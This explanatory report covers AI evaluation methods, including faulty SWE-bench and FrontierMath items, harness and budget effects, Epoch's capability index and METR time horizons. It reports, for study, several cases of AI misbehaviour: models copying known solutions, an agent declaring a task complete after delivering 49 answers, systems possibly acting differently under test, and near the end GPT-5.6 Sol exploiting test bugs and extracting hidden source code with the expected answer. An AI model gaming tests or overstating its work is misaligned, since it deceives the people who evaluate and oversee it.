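SWE-bench Verified is named for a check in 2024, when software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, three engineers to a problem, and OpenAI kept 500. Progress on the benchmark later slowed near 80%. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

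At least 59.4% of these problems had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one set of tests required a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features. One problem came from a code change that fixed three issues, and the tests covered all of them even though the description mentioned only one.

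The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the room for improvement may have been only about three points, rather than the apparent 19.

The 59.4% figure does not apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI audited those that a strong model often failed, and faulty problems are likely to be more common among them. Such an audit will also rarely find tests that accept wrong solutions, because those tests make a problem look easy.

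OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro for both kinds of fault. An automated filter checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its February 2026 recommendation to use the benchmark.

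If all of the estimated 30% of broken tasks were impossible, no system could score above 70%, yet the best score was 80.3%. Some broken tasks are too easy, which explains part of the gap. The engineers named weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Without these, about 25% of the tasks should be harder than intended, and the ceiling rises to about 75%. Models may have gained the remaining five points by guessing unstated details or knowing the original fix, or the reviewers may have been too strict.

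Both explanations have some support. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied existing solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, based on an independent audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%, which would limit scores to 76–85%.

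Tasks written by experts can also contain errors. Epoch AI initially reported that second reviews of a random sample of FrontierMath problems had found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. If the early and later reviews counted errors in the same way, the early ones caught about one in eight of the flawed problems in their sample.

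Models have thus become useful for checking the benchmarks that test them. When a strong model repeatedly reaches an answer different from the official one, a mathematician has a reason to recheck the problem. A person should still make the final decision, since an evaluator who simply adopts the models' answers will add their shared mistakes to the answer key. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. If so, the errors did little harm to a buyer comparing systems, but would have misled a regulator who relied on the scores themselves.

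### Choosing the harness

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day because the two tests used different harnesses. OpenAI's earlier work on GPT-5.6 Sol explains how a harness can hold a model back. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

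When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it also uses these settings in its products.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
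|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the Standard harness, going from low to maximum effort raised the score by 45 points. In the Provider Adapter harness, effort made almost no difference because the score was already close to 100%. An evaluator who used only one harness would have reached the wrong general conclusion about how much extra reasoning helps this model.

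The Standard figure of 62.7% is the right one for comparing GPT-6 Astra with models from other companies, since they are all tested through the same minimal interface. However, OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that removes it may hurt them more than models trained differently. The 99.9% figure is better for a buyer who will use the model with OpenAI's own features, or for a regulator concerned with what the model can do.

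An evaluator who uses the 99.9% to measure progress needs to compare it with a score for GPT-5.6 Sol that was also obtained with context management switched on. The nearest available figure is OpenAI's 38.3%, but that comes from the public games, while the 99.9% comes from the semi-private ones. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses with clear labels.

### Setting the budget

An evaluator also has to decide how much computation a system may use on each task. This budget is usually a limit on tokens, which include the text a model reads, its reasoning and its answers. A system that reaches the limit fails the task even if it was close to a solution.

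In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how scores change with the inference budget. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with budgets ten to several hundred times as large as usual, and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert questions from many subjects, the budget was 5 million tokens instead of the typical 64,000. When a session grew long, the harness summarised the earlier part. The models could also submit new answers up to 999 times.

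Larger budgets substantially raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath, the cybersecurity tests and TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Scores on other benchmarks rose less. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A small fixed budget can therefore understate progress. Suppose an old system scores 30% with a small budget and 35% with a large one, while its successor scores 40% and 60%. The improvement is 10 points with the small budget and 25 with the large one.

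McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of scores against budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the evaluator has found only a lower bound. A flat curve is more informative, but it may also reflect a time limit or a poor way of handling long sessions.

The results also depend on the feedback the model gets after each attempt. In one version, the harness reported whether the model's answer was right, and in the other it only confirmed that the answer had been saved. The first version resembles an attack on a computer, where the attacker can see whether it worked, but it overestimates how well the model would do on an open research question, where nobody knows the answer. Some samples were also small, with only 12 problems from FrontierMath, so the scores are not comparable with published ones.

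Letting an AI agent use more tokens doesn't help indefinitely. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured the quality of agents' solutions to open-ended tasks as they used more tokens, using the Elo rating scale from chess. The agents improved quickly at first and then slowed, until a single long attempt did worse than several fresh attempts with the same total number of tokens. Human contestants improved at an increasing rate. An evaluator with a large token budget should therefore try dividing it between several attempts as well as using it all on one.

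Some failures under a budget have other causes. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents could turn their own abilities into cheap software that handles large workloads, with a limit of 5 million tokens. Many runs hit the limit, and some agents improved substantially when the experimenters removed it. But in 39 of the 60 original runs, the agent stopped on its own. One of these agents delivered 49 answers for a workload of millions and declared the task complete with almost 4.95 million tokens left.

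### Elicitation and low scores

Choosing a good harness and budget is part of elicitation, the work of bringing out a system's best performance. Prompts matter too. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested chain-of-thought prompting by putting eight worked examples, with the reasoning written out, before each question. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The gain disappeared when they asked for a row of dots instead of the reasoning, so the extra text alone did not explain it.

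*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) reported a similar effect from an even simpler change, adding only the words "Let's think step by step" before the answer. A version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, with no retraining, improved from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems. An evaluator who had tested it only with plain questions would have measured its scores correctly but underestimated its ability at arithmetic.

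Davidson, Denain and colleagues tried to express such gains in a common unit in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). The compute-equivalent gain from an improvement is C′/C, where C is the training compute of a model with the improvement and C′ is the training compute a model without it would need to match its score. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20.

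Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5. Chain-of-thought prompting exceeded 9 on many benchmarks but made each answer about ten times as expensive. Techniques that required further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many people who could never train the model itself can afford them. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers apply precautions before a model reaches a dangerous level.

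These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' experiments and have little confidence in any single one. Each gain also applies only to the benchmark it was measured on. Training a model on examples of people following instructions gave a gain above 3,900 on instruction following and none on many other language tests. The figures also don't measure how much untapped ability today's models have. Developers now train models to reason before they answer, so a prompt that asks for reasoning should add less.

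A low score is weak evidence that a system lacks an ability unless the evaluator has worked hard to elicit it. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a system has an ability or lacks it, and that the test would reveal the ability 60% of the time if it were there. After a failure, the probability that the system has the ability is still 29%. If better elicitation would reveal the ability 95% of the time, a failure would reduce that probability to about 5%.

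The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among leading AI developers, suggests matching this effort to what a realistic attacker could manage. It advises testers to distinguish failures caused by a poor prompt or broken tool, which an attacker could fix, from those caused by a lasting limit of the model. A model may fail a dangerous task only because its developer trained it to refuse, so some developers keep versions that refuse less often for testing. Systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

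An evaluator can check for weak elicitation by giving a second team more time and better tools. If the score rises, the first result understated the system's capability. If it doesn't, there is stronger evidence that the system lacks the capability, but only with the techniques that exist at the time. Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting helped large models but not small ones, so a method that failed on one model is worth trying again on the next. The Frontier Model Forum recommends treating results as valid for a limited period, because users often find better prompts and tools within months of a model's release.

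## Combining many scores into one scale

No single benchmark can track AI systems for long. An easy test soon stops distinguishing between the best systems, and every older system scores close to zero on a hard one. To compare systems released years apart, an evaluator has to combine scores from many tests, and simply averaging them doesn't work.

Suppose model A scores 80% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one, while model B takes only the hard test and scores 50%. Both average 50%, although B beat A by 30 points on the test they share. The average favours whichever model took easier tests. Counting only the tests both models took discards most of the data, and a model from 2023 may share no test with one from 2026. Even when every model takes every test, the scores are hard to average, because guessing earns about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test and 0% on FrontierMath.

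### From scores to a scale

Examiners solved a similar problem long ago with item response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together, from who solved what. It lets them compare students who took different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI models, treating each benchmark as one item. Their equation is

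score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Its graph is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Ho and colleagues compare this to chess, where puzzles as well as players have ratings.

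The equation can rank models A and B. Suppose both tests have a slope of 4, with difficulties of 2.3 and 3.0, and A has a capability of 2.65, the value that Ho and colleagues estimated for GPT-5. On the easy test, 4 × (2.65 − 2.3) = 1.4, and σ(1.4) is about 80%. On the hard test, 4 × (2.65 − 3.0) = −1.4, which gives about 20%. Model B scored 50% on the hard test, so its capability must equal that test's difficulty, 3.0. This is 0.35 higher than A's capability, and the equation predicts that B would score 94% on the easy test.

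A's score on the easy test is enough to place A at 2.65, so the two models could be compared even if A had never taken the hard test and they had no test in common. The comparison does require other models that took both tests, because their results determine how far apart the two difficulties are. For example, a model that scores 50% on the easy test should score about 6% on the hard one.

The slope determines how wide a range of models a benchmark can separate. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes 2.77/α units of capability, where α is the slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a machine-learning test, with the first ARC-AGI puzzle set. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI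 is better at separating two models whose capability is close to its difficulty, but it saturates sooner.

### Fitting the Rosetta Stone scale

Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. In the extreme case of a model with only one score, some value of C will always match that score exactly, so the score gives no information about how the benchmark relates to others.

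Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores (least squares). It also adds a small penalty for large values (regularisation). Without the penalty, a model with only perfect scores would have no best estimate of its capability, because a higher value would always fit slightly better.

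Even the best fit doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit, so someone has to choose them, as Anders Celsius did for temperature. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference between them matters. Doubling all of them and halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The estimates changed little when they used other benchmarks instead.

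Epoch AI's public index, the ECI, sets its scale by fixing the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is one-twentieth of the gap between them. Ratios between scores have no meaning, so a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than one at 150.

### Testing the fit

A scale with 253 adjustable numbers will fit past scores fairly well even if it has little predictive value. A stricter check is to hide a tenth of the scores, fit the scale to the rest, predict the hidden ones, and repeat until every score has been hidden once. Ho and colleagues report that these predictions accounted for 86% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.86), with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough to show whether a model is near the frontier, but too rough for a regulator who needs to know whether it scores above 80% on a particular test.

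A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% predicted the scores as well as the S-curve did, with an R² of 0.87, so we can't tell from these data which shape is right. The choice still affects how far apart the scale puts models that score near the top or bottom of a benchmark.

Ho and colleagues checked their capability scores against METR's time horizons, which were not in their data. They used about 60% of the models to relate capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then predicted the time horizons of the rest with an R² of 0.85. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. These R² values are inflated for any measure that rises over time, because newer models tend to do better on everything. Epoch AI has since added METR's time horizons to the data behind the ECI, so they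 are no longer an independent check on it.

Developers may also train for the benchmarks they advertise. Ho and colleagues estimated capability separately from 9 benchmarks on which leading developers had published results and 10 on which they had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, slightly less than the gap between GPT-5 and its predecessor o3. This difference was not statistically significant, since random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. With so few benchmarks, however, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

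Possible contamination of older benchmarks is another reason for caution. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, fitted a similar scale to 4,605 scores of 782 models to measure how fast AI prices fall after adjusting for quality improvements. Ten older benchmarks link the earlier and later models. Zhu could test nine of them for signs of contamination, and six showed different patterns for newer models than for older ones, as would happen if their questions had leaked into training data.

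Removing those six barely changed the models' order, with a rank correlation of 0.998 (1 would mean an identical order). But it roughly halved the estimated contribution of rising capability to the fall in prices under two of Zhu's three statistical methods. Under the third, the change was smaller and could have been due to chance. A scale can therefore rank models reliably while the distances between them depend heavily on a few benchmarks, which is a problem when using it to measure the pace of progress.

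### The current index

In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates the ECI. The equation is the same, but the fit is now Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best estimate. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason for the change. A model's ECI is the average of its plausible values, and Epoch AI publishes it with a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

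The new method also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. They also report that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, breaking GPT-6 Astra's record of 169.

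GPT-6 Astra had scored 166 in September, according to Lee. Its score could rise without any change to the model, because Epoch AI refits all the values together whenever it adds models or scores. The switch to Bayesian methods moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, so most of the three-point rise probably came from new data. Comparing two models requires values from the same edition of the index, because these revisions alone could create a difference of several points between a September value and a November one.

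Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 264 models and 59 benchmarks in the index as of September. Epoch AI runs 13 benchmarks itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' own reports for the other 14, which are mostly older tests. Developers can choose which results to report, so Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards, which publish unfavorable results as well as favorable ones.

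Epoch AI rescales the scores before the fit so that random guessing counts as 0% and the highest achievable score as 100%. On a four-option test, a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25)/75, or 60%. The old version of FrontierMath Tier 4 had faults in about 40% of its problems, so a raw score of 19% becomes 19/60, or 32%. This correction assumes that no model can get credit on a faulty problem. If some models do, the adjusted scores are too high.

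When a model has several scores on the same benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI keeps the best one. This suits a measure of capability, though a model tested in more settings has more chances of a lucky result.

The Bayesian fit includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores outside that range are weak evidence of where the model belongs on the scale. Epoch AI replaces scores of exactly 0% and 100% with 0.1% and 99.9%, because the fit describes the scatter of scores around their expected values with a beta distribution, which cannot produce exactly 0% or 100%.

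The value that replaces a 100% score is arbitrary, and *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) criticises the index for depending on it. Near 100%, the logistic equation turns small differences in score into large differences in capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.99% to about 44 points above. A model's other scores and the allowance for noise reduce the effect on its ECI, but the problem is worst for the strongest models because they have the most scores of 100%.

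### Whether one number is enough

The equation assumes that a single number describes each model's capability. Since every slope is positive, the model with the higher C should have the higher expected score on every benchmark. Real results break this rule. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its capability predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher.

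A single number can summarize much of a model's performance, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same field and 0.68 for pairs in different fields. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's test scores and attributed it to a common factor, general intelligence.

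For AI models, part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged 6 to 16, height and reading ability rise together, although neither causes the other. Similarly, models from 2019 to 2025 will rank in much the same order on any two benchmarks, even if the benchmarks measure unrelated skills. The rankings may agree much less if they include only models released in a single year.

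In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham used principal component analysis to look for further dimensions in benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of what remains. The first sum, or component, accounted for about half of the variation. All its main weights were positive and of similar size, so it looks like general capability.

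The second component gave positive weights to office work and computer use, and negative weights to understanding videos and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models, and GPT-5 scored lowest, so Burnham named it "Claudiness". This component was only slightly larger than the second component of random data of the same shape. He also filled in models' missing scores using those of the most similar models, which may have hidden real differences between them.

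Burnham offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so raising it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them. Benchmark data would look much the same in either world. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

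The difference matters most for abilities that nobody has tested. A high ECI would be good evidence that a model can do something new in the deep world, but much weaker evidence in the contingent world, because a developer might never have trained the model for anything similar. Burnham suggests finding an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data and checking whether its scores follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't easily tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

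A single scale works even less well for comparing models with people. Most people solve nearly all the ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than chance on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Many models show the opposite pattern, and a single ability score can't account for both. In the summer of 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI extended the index to four abilities and fitted nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, alongside the models. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, so a model can make up for weakness in one ability with strength in another.

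| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, visual physics puzzles | Probably above the average adult, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long freelance and programming tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA and similar tests | Unclear, because nobody had run these tests on the leading models |

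This version predicted left-out scores far better than a single number did, but it is less well supported. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and without added assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. To get a stable answer, the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The assumption that new releases improve also makes this version a poor choice for testing whether progress has slowed, at least for models with few scores.

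A simpler alternative is a separate index for each field, like the software engineering index on which GPT-6 Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in September. On the mathematics index, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170. Epoch AI puts the field indexes on the same scale as the general one, so 170 means the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. Field indexes are especially useful for judging danger because, as Epoch AI warns, a highly specialised model may have a low general ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

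### Fitted and fixed weights

Any combined score gives some tests more influence than others. In the least-squares fit that Ho and colleagues used, a test's influence depends on how steeply its predicted score s rises with capability, not on weights that someone chose directly. That slope is α × s × (1 − s), where α sets the steepness of the test's curve. It is 0.25α at a score of 50% but only about 0.02α at 98%. A benchmark therefore has most influence on the capability estimates of models near its own difficulty and very little on those of models that saturate it, so old tests lose their influence on new models without anyone having to remove them.

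But the number of benchmarks in a field also affects the result. Suppose a model's programming score implies a capability of 2.0 and its mathematics score implies 3.0. If both have equal influence, the fit puts the model near 2.5. Splitting the mathematics test into two halves of similar difficulty moves the fit to about 2.67, although the model has answered no new questions. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. It can affect the ECI because its 59 benchmarks include closely related pairs, such as two versions of ARC-AGI and two of the computer-use test OSWorld. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI avoids one form of double counting by leaving out a model's score on an old version if the model also has a score on the corrected version.

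Item response theory usually avoids the problem by using the answers to individual questions, which don't change with how the questions are grouped. Ho and colleagues couldn't do this because many benchmarks publish only overall scores. Using individual answers would also create a different imbalance, because the general-knowledge test MMLU has about 16,000 questions and FrontierMath Tier 4 has a few dozen. MMLU could therefore dominate the estimates for any model for which it is neither trivial nor impossible.

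The designers of an index with fixed weights choose openly how much each capability counts. The company Artificial Analysis publishes indexes for fields such as law, health care and finance. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the company runs every benchmark itself and uses a classification of work activities to weight capabilities by how often they appear in real tasks in each field. Choosing these weights is close to choosing the distribution of tasks, Q, in Dhar and colleagues' definition of generality. A lawyer can inspect the weights and disagree with them. Existing models' scores don't change when a new model is added, or when a benchmark is split in two, as long as the halves share its original weight.

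A fixed-weight index needs a score for every model on every component. An average of percentages also stops separating the best models as they near the maximum score on its components, and if the publisher then replaces those components, it has to rerun old models to keep the series comparable. These limits are acceptable to a law firm that is choosing between two current models and wants a score based on legal work. A researcher comparing models from 2023 and 2026 usually has to rely on a fitted scale such as the ECI, because the older model may no longer be available to test.

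## Expressing capability in human working time

A point on the ECI means little to someone who has used neither of the two models that define the scale. METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled human needs to do a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a system has a 50% chance of completing.

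### How METR estimates a time horizon

The version of METR's test used for most published horizons has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A program marks each result as a pass or a fail. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to complete the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI.

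A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The ordinary average would be two and a half hours, because the slow attempt raises it more.

Many tasks have no measured human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because valid timings were missing. Long tasks are affected most. When METR released this version in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

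The system under test then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, inside a harness that limits its tokens and time. METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape as in the ECI, to the results:

p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how fast success falls each time the length doubles. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Some tasks are close variants of each other, so METR weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 therefore counts as four tasks.

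Suppose a system has a horizon of 4 hours and β is 0.6. A one-hour task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so p = σ(0.6 × 2), or about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, which gives 23%. To find the 80% horizon, we solve σ(x) = 0.8, which gives x = 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 halvings, and 4 hours halved 2.31 times is about 48 minutes. A user who needs an 80% success rate can therefore use this system only for tasks of less than an hour.

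### What the number means

A four-hour horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the system can work alone. METR finds that systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A series of short tasks also doesn't count as one long task. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

METR times people who haven't worked on the project before and can't draw on earlier conversations with colleagues, so it compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knows the code may need much less time.

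A model with a 50% success rate may still always succeed on some tasks and always fail on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to METR's first estimate of GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Trying again after a failure therefore helps less than the average success rate suggests.

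### The series and its doubling times

METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting on 3 March 2026. The first five horizons below are from its January release, before the correction.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | Before |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | Before |
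| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5–66 hours | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Not available | After |

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the value for Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

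The mistake was a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong system passes most of the tasks, so its curve crosses 50% near or beyond the end of the data, and a shallower curve crosses at a longer task length. In a note on its modelling assumptions, also from March 2026, METR reported that removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models.

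METR published a newer and longer test on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. The account is second-hand and covers a different set of tasks, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the others.

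Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time at about seven months, using models released since 2019. METR recalculated it in January 2026 for three periods, on the old tasks and the new ones.

| Models released | Doubling time, 170 old tasks | Doubling time, 228 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) |
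| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The new test covers only 14 models, none from before 2023. METR used the old test's values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which is partly why the first row hardly changes.

In the other rows, progress looks faster on the new tasks, mainly because they lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It is hard to say which mix is right, since METR had no strict rule for selecting tasks in either case.

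All of these doubling times predate the March correction, but the correction makes little difference to them because a 20% cut is about a third of one doubling, and the trend since 2024 covers about eight doublings.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR can't estimate a time horizon without tasks both shorter and longer than it, and The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR called the test "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February 2026, and since May it has warned on its tracker that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

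Claude Opus 4.6 shows how sensitive a horizon near the limit can be to a few failures on easy tasks. METR's March note recalculates the model's 12-hour horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon falls to 9 hours, even though this assumes better performance than the model achieved. A steep logistic curve gives failures on very easy tasks almost no probability, so a few such failures force the fit to a shallower slope, which pushes the 50% crossing outward. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours.

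A few tasks can shift the estimated horizon just as much. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes on METR's private tasks alone, almost entirely because the model did so well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

Errors in the task lengths add to the problem. METR estimates that 80% of single timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably there partly because their lengths were overestimated. METR's rough correction for this lowers the best models' horizons by around 30%, but the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

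GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depends on how METR scores cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. When METR evaluated Sol in June 2026, the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had run in its standard harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
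|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so almost nothing constrained the curve.

METR considers none of the three numbers robust. Counting cheating as success overstates what the model can do, since finding an answer in the test files is a different skill from working it out. But counting it as failure may understate capability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have solved the task without it. It would be better to close the loophole and run the task again. METR instead judged from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied that Sol was not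 far ahead of its rivals.

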